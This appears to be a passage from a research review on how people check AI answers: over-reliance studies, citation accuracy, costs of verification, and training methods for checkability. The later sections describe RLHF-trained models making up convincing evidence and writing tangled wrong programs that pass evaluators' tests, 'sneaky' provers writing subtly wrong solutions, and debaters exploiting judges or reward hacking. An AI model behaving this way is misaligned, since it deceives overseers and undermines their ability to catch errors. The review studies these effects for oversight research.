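| Experiment | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *D* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 73% → 80% | 68% → 77% | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
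| Si and colleagues | 79% → 87% | 46% → 57% | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Jain and colleagues | 79% → 86% | 36% → about 55% | 0.43 → 0.31 | 1.18 → 0.95 |

In all three experiments, the explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the first two, *d′* barely changed, so people weren't much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they needed less convincing to agree. The same may be true of Irons and colleagues' results, where *d′* was about 1.97 with the full article, 1.87 with the paragraphs and 1.83 with the explanation. These are rough estimates, particularly for the explanation, because people accepted nearly all the correct answers.

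If explanations mainly lower people's standards, hiding the verdict until people have studied the evidence might keep their standards higher. People who have seen a verdict may look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. But someone who doesn't know what the AI concluded may waste time on irrelevant evidence, and someone in a hurry may skip straight to the verdict.

An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same evidence and verdict in opposite orders. It would need to control for whether people commit to an answer before seeing both, since that could affect their judgement whatever the order. The study of doctors treating injured children came close to this design. It showed patients' details before a recommendation, but no group saw the recommendation first.

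### How often citations support the claims

Evidence can help only if it is relevant to the claim. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were mostly accurate, and Jain and colleagues used a program to check their quotations. An ordinary chatbot's citations may be much less reliable.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures of how well citations support statements. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they're attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but no single one does.

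Suppose an answer makes four factual statements. The first has two citations, each supporting half of it. The second has one citation that supports it and one that is irrelevant. The third has a citation that doesn't support it, and the fourth has none. Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 60%.

Low recall leaves users with statements they can't check from the sources provided, and low precision wastes their time on pages that don't help. A system could increase recall by citing every page on the internet, but its precision would be very low. Neither measures whether a statement is true, because the source may be wrong.

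In early 2023, Liu and colleagues asked people to evaluate four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have citations that were less likely to support the text, possibly because engines that copied closely from their sources produced well-supported but less relevant text.

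Later systems do more research, but their citations can still be unreliable. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which search many web pages to write a report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and checked their citations in three ways. These are some of the results:

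| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only glances at a source would therefore usually find a working page on the right topic, even when it doesn't support the claim. In one respect, these citations are worse than a broken link, which would give the user a reason to be suspicious.

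The last column may make the AI's citations look worse than they are. A language model decided whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. If a paragraph had a single citation at the end, their program also applied that citation to every earlier sentence, although the AI may have meant it to support only the last.

Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites another, based on real requests to Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests used different questions and scoring methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

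Even measures with the same name can differ. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) measures "citation precision" by instructing the judging model to accept a citation as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. Liu and colleagues would count such a citation only if other citations supported the rest of the statement. Anyone comparing two systems' citation scores needs to know which definition each score uses.

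Letting an AI do more research doesn't necessarily improve its citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's search tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a user would have had to read the pages closely to notice the decline.

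## Do people check when they can, and what does it cost them?

Reading every source closely would catch more of an AI's mistakes, but it can take more time than the mistakes are worth. Checking an output pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss the user avoids by catching it, and *C* is the verification cost, including the value of the user's time and effort.

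Suppose a firm uses an AI to copy the amounts on suppliers' invoices into its accounts. The AI gets 10% of the entries wrong, a check catches 70% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $200. Checking an entry then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.70 × $200 = $14, so it is worthwhile if it takes $6 of an employee's time. If a better model gets only 2% of the entries wrong, the same check saves $2.80, which is less than it costs. Checking is worthwhile only while the error rate is above about 4.3%.

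A more accurate model therefore weakens the incentive to check, but the firm can still be better off. Without any checking, the better model's errors cost the firm $4 per invoice. The worse model costs it $12 per invoice even with checking, $6 for the employee's time and $6 for the errors the employee misses.

But the better model's remaining errors may be harder to see. If a check catches only 40% of them, it saves $1.60. The average error rate can also mislead. The 2% might be an average of 0.5% on nine-tenths of the invoices and 15.5% on the rest, such as those in foreign currencies. Checking a foreign-currency invoice would then save $21.70 and checking an ordinary one would save 70 cents, but an employee who knows only the average would check neither.

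The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the employee rejects 5% of the correct entries and spends $20 redoing each one, checking costs about another dollar per invoice. That hardly matters when a check saves $14, but it takes away about a third of the benefit when a check saves $2.80.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is at least partly a choice, whereas some researchers see it as a cognitive bias in which people see an answer and stop thinking. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, often without being aware of it. If so, people should accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves, or when a right answer earns them more.

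This account also suggests why explanations failed in earlier experiments. Reading an explanation of an answer can take about as much effort as working out the answer, so people have no new reason to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their predictions in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path crossed a wall. Participants practised with feedback first, but nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

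The paper's main estimates are coefficients that appear to be differences in log-odds, because one interval extends past 150 and so can't be in percentage points. On that reading, the table shows how each change multiplied the odds that participants accepted a wrong answer.

| Change | Maze size | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 | × 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
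| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 25 × 25 | × 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | × 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | × 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | × 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Reward of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | × 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

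Highlighting the path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, where finding a path is hard but tracing one is still fairly easy. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" contained the same information, but participants had to match each word to a step in the maze, and the directions had no detectable effect compared with no explanation. People also checked more carefully when more money was at stake.

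In another study, participants could earn 100 credits with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits if they also saw the AI's path through the maze. In the medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The difference was worth only about two cents, but it shows that people noticed the difference in effort and would accept less pay to reduce it.

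The results for the smaller mazes are less clear than Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. They conclude that explanations make no difference in easy mazes, but the interval in the first row is so wide that the path could have helped a great deal or done harm. There was also little room for improvement in the easy mazes, since without explanations the odds of accepting a wrong answer were roughly 50 times higher in the medium ones.

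The most effective explanation turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the designers could only do this because they knew where the path broke the rules, and a system that could detect its own illegal move wouldn't need a person to reject the answer.

Two earlier studies by the same team tested similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages. The team stopped them early because the effect didn't look large, and later explained that the "hard" version was too easy. It had five paragraphs instead of one, but many participants said they just skimmed them for key words. That may be right, but an explanation based on effort can fit almost any result if researchers decide how much effort a task takes after seeing what people did. A stronger test would measure how long people need to do a task and to check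 an answer, then use those times to predict who will check.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to make their own choice before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

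The participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These results come from the 199 people whose answers the researchers kept:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
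| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points when people were identifying the ingredient. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People with no AI still did much better than either group when the AI would have been wrong.

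Forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, so people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, people would have found the right ingredient in about 72% of the remaining meals with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. Their error discrimination *D* would then be about 0.08 with an immediate suggestion and 0.19 with forcing. Forcing seems to have helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, but at this AI's accuracy, the gain when it was wrong and the loss when it was right nearly cancelled out. If these rates stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

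Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Average trust was also lower (3.72, compared with 3.91), but this difference wasn't significant, and neither was the difference in how much people wanted to use the system.

The ratings fell mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the half of the sample with more of this trait, forcing reduced trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system often from 3.75 to 3.44. But when the AI was wrong, forcing also raised the share of their decisions that were entirely correct from 2% to 11%, while the rise from 3% to 6% in the other half wasn't significant. A designer who judged the system by users' trust would probably have removed forcing for the people it helped most.

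Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. In terms of the rule, forcing makes people spend some of the effort *C* whether or not a check is worthwhile, but doesn't reduce *C* as a highlighted path does. Buçinca and colleagues recommend forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

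### How often people open the sources

People seem to open sources much less often in everyday use than in experiments, where they know that someone is studying their answers. Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to the results page. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

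The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, but recorded no more than three sources for each, so a click on a fourth source would count as leaving for another site. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* also reports the 15% and 8%, but apparently from the same data. This 2026 paper notes that the data can't show whether summaries reduced clicks. Searches with summaries were more often long or phrased as questions, so people may have wanted different things from them.

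A low click rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Many searches are about trivial things, and an answer isn't worth a minute of checking if being wrong would do no harm. Some users may already know enough to judge the summary. On the other hand, people may click on a source to read more, without comparing it with the summary's claims.

In a newer study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people also seldom opened references. Participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when the system's references were less accurate.

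People opened sources more often in the experiments in earlier sections. They did so in about a quarter of cases in Kim and colleagues' study, and 63% of Kornowicz's evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence in every round. These studies counted different things, but the contrast suggests that laboratory results overstate how much an optional source will help, since evidence can't raise *D* for someone who never opens it.

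### Checks by researchers and programmers

Even professionals, whose mistakes can be expensive, may not always check AI outputs. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, which helps researchers review the scientific literature. At several points, it stops until a researcher approves or changes the AI's work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking.

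This was what people said they would do, and they might be more careful with a review they had to publish. The other 41 wouldn't necessarily check either. Still, the result shows the weakness of a mandatory checkpoint, which can require a click before the system continues but can't detect whether the person read anything first.

Scientists who use AI to write code usually check it in some way, but rarely in a way that leaves a record others can use. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described one task and how they had judged the AI's code. Researchers reported running the code in 52.8% of the accounts. Others inspected the output, read the code or looked at a graph. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

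Running code catches errors that make it crash, but a program can run smoothly and still use the wrong formula. Scientists often write code because they don't know what the answer should be, so a wrong number may not look wrong. An automated test takes longer to write, but the researcher can run it again whenever the code changes, so the rule's *C* falls with every later use.

The figures describe what people chose to mention about one remembered task, so they may understate how much checking happened. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly referred to a set of automated tests. They also found that researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with how they had checked. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their ability to do the task alone. Asking users whether they feel able to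 check an output is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can.

People who set out to check something may combine several methods. For *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension for checking statistical claims in a news article. It offered an automatic fact-check, a chatbot, the data table and a tool for drawing charts. Some participants started with the AI and confirmed its answer themselves, some started with the data and used the AI as a supplement, and others used both side by side. They mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions.

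Users trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. That makes sense if one of the tools is a chart the user has drawn from the data. Agreement between the chatbot and the automatic fact-check is weaker evidence, because two AI tools can make the same mistake.

### Whether trust replaces checking

The survey described in the first section found no detectable correlation between trust and self-reported checking. Pyae therefore argues that helping people check an AI doesn't conflict with giving them a system they can trust, as it could if people checked only because they distrusted the AI.

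But this result is sensitive to five respondents who gave the same answer to every question, which tends to create a positive correlation whatever people really do. Without them, the correlation changes from .01 to −.12, with a 95% interval from −.28 to .04. The interval includes zero, but most of it is negative, so people who trust a chatbot more may check it slightly less.

Other studies do find that trust is related to how people use AI output. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to choose an ingredient it had wrongly suggested. O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI examined its output less.

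The cost-benefit rule is consistent with both findings. Trust lowers a person's estimate of *p*, so it should reduce checking, all else equal. But *L* and *C* also matter, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still check a figure before putting it in a report. In Pyae's survey, 68.0% of respondents said they always verify facts, 51.6% numbers, and 36.6% creative ideas. One described the chatbot as a "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it".

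Two-thirds of Pyae's respondents agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, but in the browsing data, Google users clicked on a summary's sources in 1% of visits. The gap may be partly because the groups and tools were different, and because people don't act on everything they look up. Respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

Judging by Pyae's survey, companies have little commercial reason to support checking. Satisfaction correlated at .48 with asking the chatbot to improve an answer, but at only .21 with verifying one, and the weaker relationship wasn't significant in a rank correlation.

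### What checking costs, and who pays

Few of these studies measured how long checking takes. In Si and colleagues' experiment, which did, people using Wikipedia passages took about two and a half minutes to check each claim. At that rate, checking a report with 200 factual claims would take more than eight hours.

Their results can also be used to estimate roughly when passages are worth the extra time they take compared with an AI's explanations. For every 100 claims, people with passages instead of explanations would catch about 4 more of the model's errors, but they would also reject about 6 more correct verdicts and spend 150 more minutes. If their time is worth $30 an hour and each false alarm costs $10, passages are worth using only if an uncaught error costs more than about $33, which is a low threshold for medical advice but a high one for trivia. The groups were small, so the true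 figure could be very different.

O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier research in which developers using the coding assistant Copilot spent a substantial share of their time verifying its suggestions. One experiment found that developers finished a task much faster with Copilot, while a field experiment with experienced programmers found that AI tools slowed them down. Neither result isolates the time spent checking, but together they show why it is hard to judge how much time a tool saves from how fast it writes code.

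Better tools can make checking easier. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues cite a system called Scrutinizer, which more than halved verification time by proposing parts of a database query for experts to confirm or correct. The highlighted path gave people a similar saving in a large maze.

People also check too little when someone else bears the loss. In the invoice example, suppose an employee pays the $6 cost of checking but would bear only $50 of the $200 loss. Checking saves the employee 0.10 × 0.70 × $50 = $3.50 on average, so they have no financial reason to do it, even though it saves $14 in total. Similarly, a researcher who approves an AI's literature review without reading it saves an afternoon, but people who later rely on the review may be harmed by its mistakes.

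If a company leaves checking to its users and 1,000 of them each spend $6 checking the same false claim, together they spend $6,000 on an error that the company might have found once and corrected for everyone.

This burden isn't evenly spread. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Alignment debt is the extra work people do when a system doesn't suit their circumstances. Among the 385 respondents they could classify, 51.9% reported problems with language or culture, 43.1% with infrastructure such as slow or expensive internet access, 33.8% with unreliable or locally irrelevant information, and 14.0% with how they had to interact with the system.

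Of the people who reported problems with information, 91.5% said they verified the AI's outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. People who reported more kinds of problems also tended to consult more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147). The AI's mistakes may have led people to check more, or people who checked more may have noticed more mistakes.

For these users, an AI trained mainly on Western sources may make more mistakes about local institutions or medicine, and checking may require expensive mobile data or sources that are hard to find. Suppose the error rate is 15% rather than 10%, and a check costs $12 rather than $6. Checking is still worthwhile, because it prevents an average of $21 in losses from errors. But the user's average cost per output is now $21, made up of $12 for the check and $9 for the errors it misses, compared with $12 in the original example. Someone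 measuring only how often people check would see no difference between the two users. Oyemike and colleagues asked whether people checked and how many sources they used, but not how much time or money checking took.

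## Can training make a model's work easier for people to check?

An interface can only help people check an answer that a model has already written. Training can change how the model writes its answers, which could make checking easier for every user at once. But a very common way of training chatbots can make their answers harder to check.

### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to write outputs that get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, this training rewards those answers too.

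Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

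| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The rates for wrong outputs cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same problems. People didn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

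Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs also became more tangled, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed every test these people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was much easier to find.

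Instead of using human ratings, training rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest official tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Passing those two tests predicted a person's judgement almost as well as another person's judgement did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A reward can therefore closely match human judgement and still be bad to train on.

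These models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and people with more time might have caught more errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and people accepted far fewer of the wrong outputs.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Training only for correct answers can make a model's work hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games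 improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

This doesn't necessarily contradict what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on true correctness. Their finding covers only wrong outputs, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' test also counted rejections of correct solutions as errors. People may reject a correct solution because they can't follow it.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were both correct and legible, which in their sense means easy to check. They adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has four steps:

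1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles, which they assign with a prompt. The "helpful" role rewards correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role rewards incorrect ones that it scores highly.
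4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting points, and begin again.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier. If the verifier gives high scores to any solution with neat arithmetic, the sneaky prover can write neat but wrong solutions, and the next verifier learns to reject them. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

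The reward that worked best puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. For each problem, the researchers subtract the average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it suits the prover's role and as a penalty if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions: a correct one that scores 2.0, a wrong one that scores 1.4 and another correct one that scores 0.2. The average is 1.2, so their rewards are +0.8, −0.2 and −1, and the second correct solution does worse than the wrong one because it was less convincing.

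The game is designed to produce two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves the problems correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game that real models can only approximate, an outcome has both properties if and only if it is stable, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy.

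The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In a late example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. Every other step is sound, and a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake.

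### What legibility costs

Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgements from contractors. In later rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, even though the new model solved many more problems. The game therefore kept solutions legible while the model's accuracy improved, but didn't make them easier to check than at the start.

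Accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in accuracy a "legibility tax".

Whether easier checking is worth the lower accuracy depends on what people do with the answers they reject. Suppose users accept everything from the 80% model because they can't follow its solutions. Out of 100 cases, they get 80 right and 20 wrong. With the 60% model, suppose they accept 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. They then accept 57 correct and 4 wrong solutions and reject 39. If they solve 60% of the rejected cases themselves, they get about 80 right in total, no better than before, and have spent time checking. But if they can send those 39 cases to a reliable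 expert, about 4 errors remain instead of 20.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution in a form that people can check. Kim and Lee built a version of this by training a solver for correctness, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game. The translator loses reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, so a good translation should also make mistakes visible.

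The result is promising, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover had no space to reason before writing its solution.

The verifier's size also matters. Kirchner and colleagues' prover wrote repetitive nonsense when the verifier was ten times smaller than the usual one, and was accurate but hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover. They couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause of both failures, but a developer might have to find a suitable verifier again for each new generation of models.

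### Models that criticise other models' work

Another approach is to leave the answer unchanged and train a model to point out the answer's flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders and colleagues, tested this with people looking for flaws in a model's answers. With the model's criticisms, they found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones. They didn't take appreciably longer, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. They also rated the answers lower, but this may only mean that they became harsher about every answer, good or bad.

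McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics to review model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the LLM critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

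But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This makes sense if checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a reviewer can run it on an empty list. A vaguer criticism, such as that the code is badly designed, is harder to test.

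McAleese and colleagues trained their critics on human ratings, so a critic could in principle earn approval by reporting a plausible bug that doesn't exist, much as Wen and colleagues' models did with wrong answers. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but produced outputs that were harder to criticise. Critics may therefore not keep up with the models whose work they review.

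### Early experiments with debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Early experiments used human debaters and questions about long stories. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found that reading the arguments had no significant effect on judges' accuracy. In one condition, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) had already reported a similar failure with judges who could look at the story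 for 90 seconds.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, had a better result. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, and only the debaters had access to the story. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy (*p* = 0.04).

Part of the benefit may have come from the debaters finding evidence. Each debater has a reason to look for passages that damage the other's case, and a judge who can't read the story has no other way to see them. In a later study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 13 of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage themselves. These findings fit Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which selected quotations helped people but arguments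 for opposite verdicts didn't.

Consultancy is also a low bar. Debate can beat a single, possibly misleading adviser without being better than a quick web search.

### Debate with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again.

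People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Guessing would be right half the time, so people were still not very accurate after a debate. The debate group also started with more wrong answers, which gave it more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

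Combining several people's judgements gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve results further.

Debate had mixed effects on language model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant.

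*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. The study tested debates about programs and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected correct answers about as often as before, so their error discrimination *D* rose by roughly the same amount.

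Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had the critic's opinion. People made a similar mistake in the experiments where an explanation led them to accept more wrong answers. With only five pairings, though, the pattern could have another cause, such as the more capable models being better at debating and judging.

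A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this is also true for people, a user could get most of debate's benefit by reading one independent criticism of an answer, which takes much less time than reading a debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models cooperate instead of debating, by reducing their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. For example, two models that disagree about a tax bill might find they disagree only about whether one expense is deductible, and the judge could then look up that rule. The paper reports better results than debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models it supervises.

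Debate can also provide the training signal. In Kenton and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

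### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a small verifier model can check, in the hope that people will find them easier to check too. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked in grade-school maths. As solutions became easier for the verifier to check, they also became easier for people, while sneaky solutions, which are wrong but written to look right, became harder for both. The evidence for sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their results.

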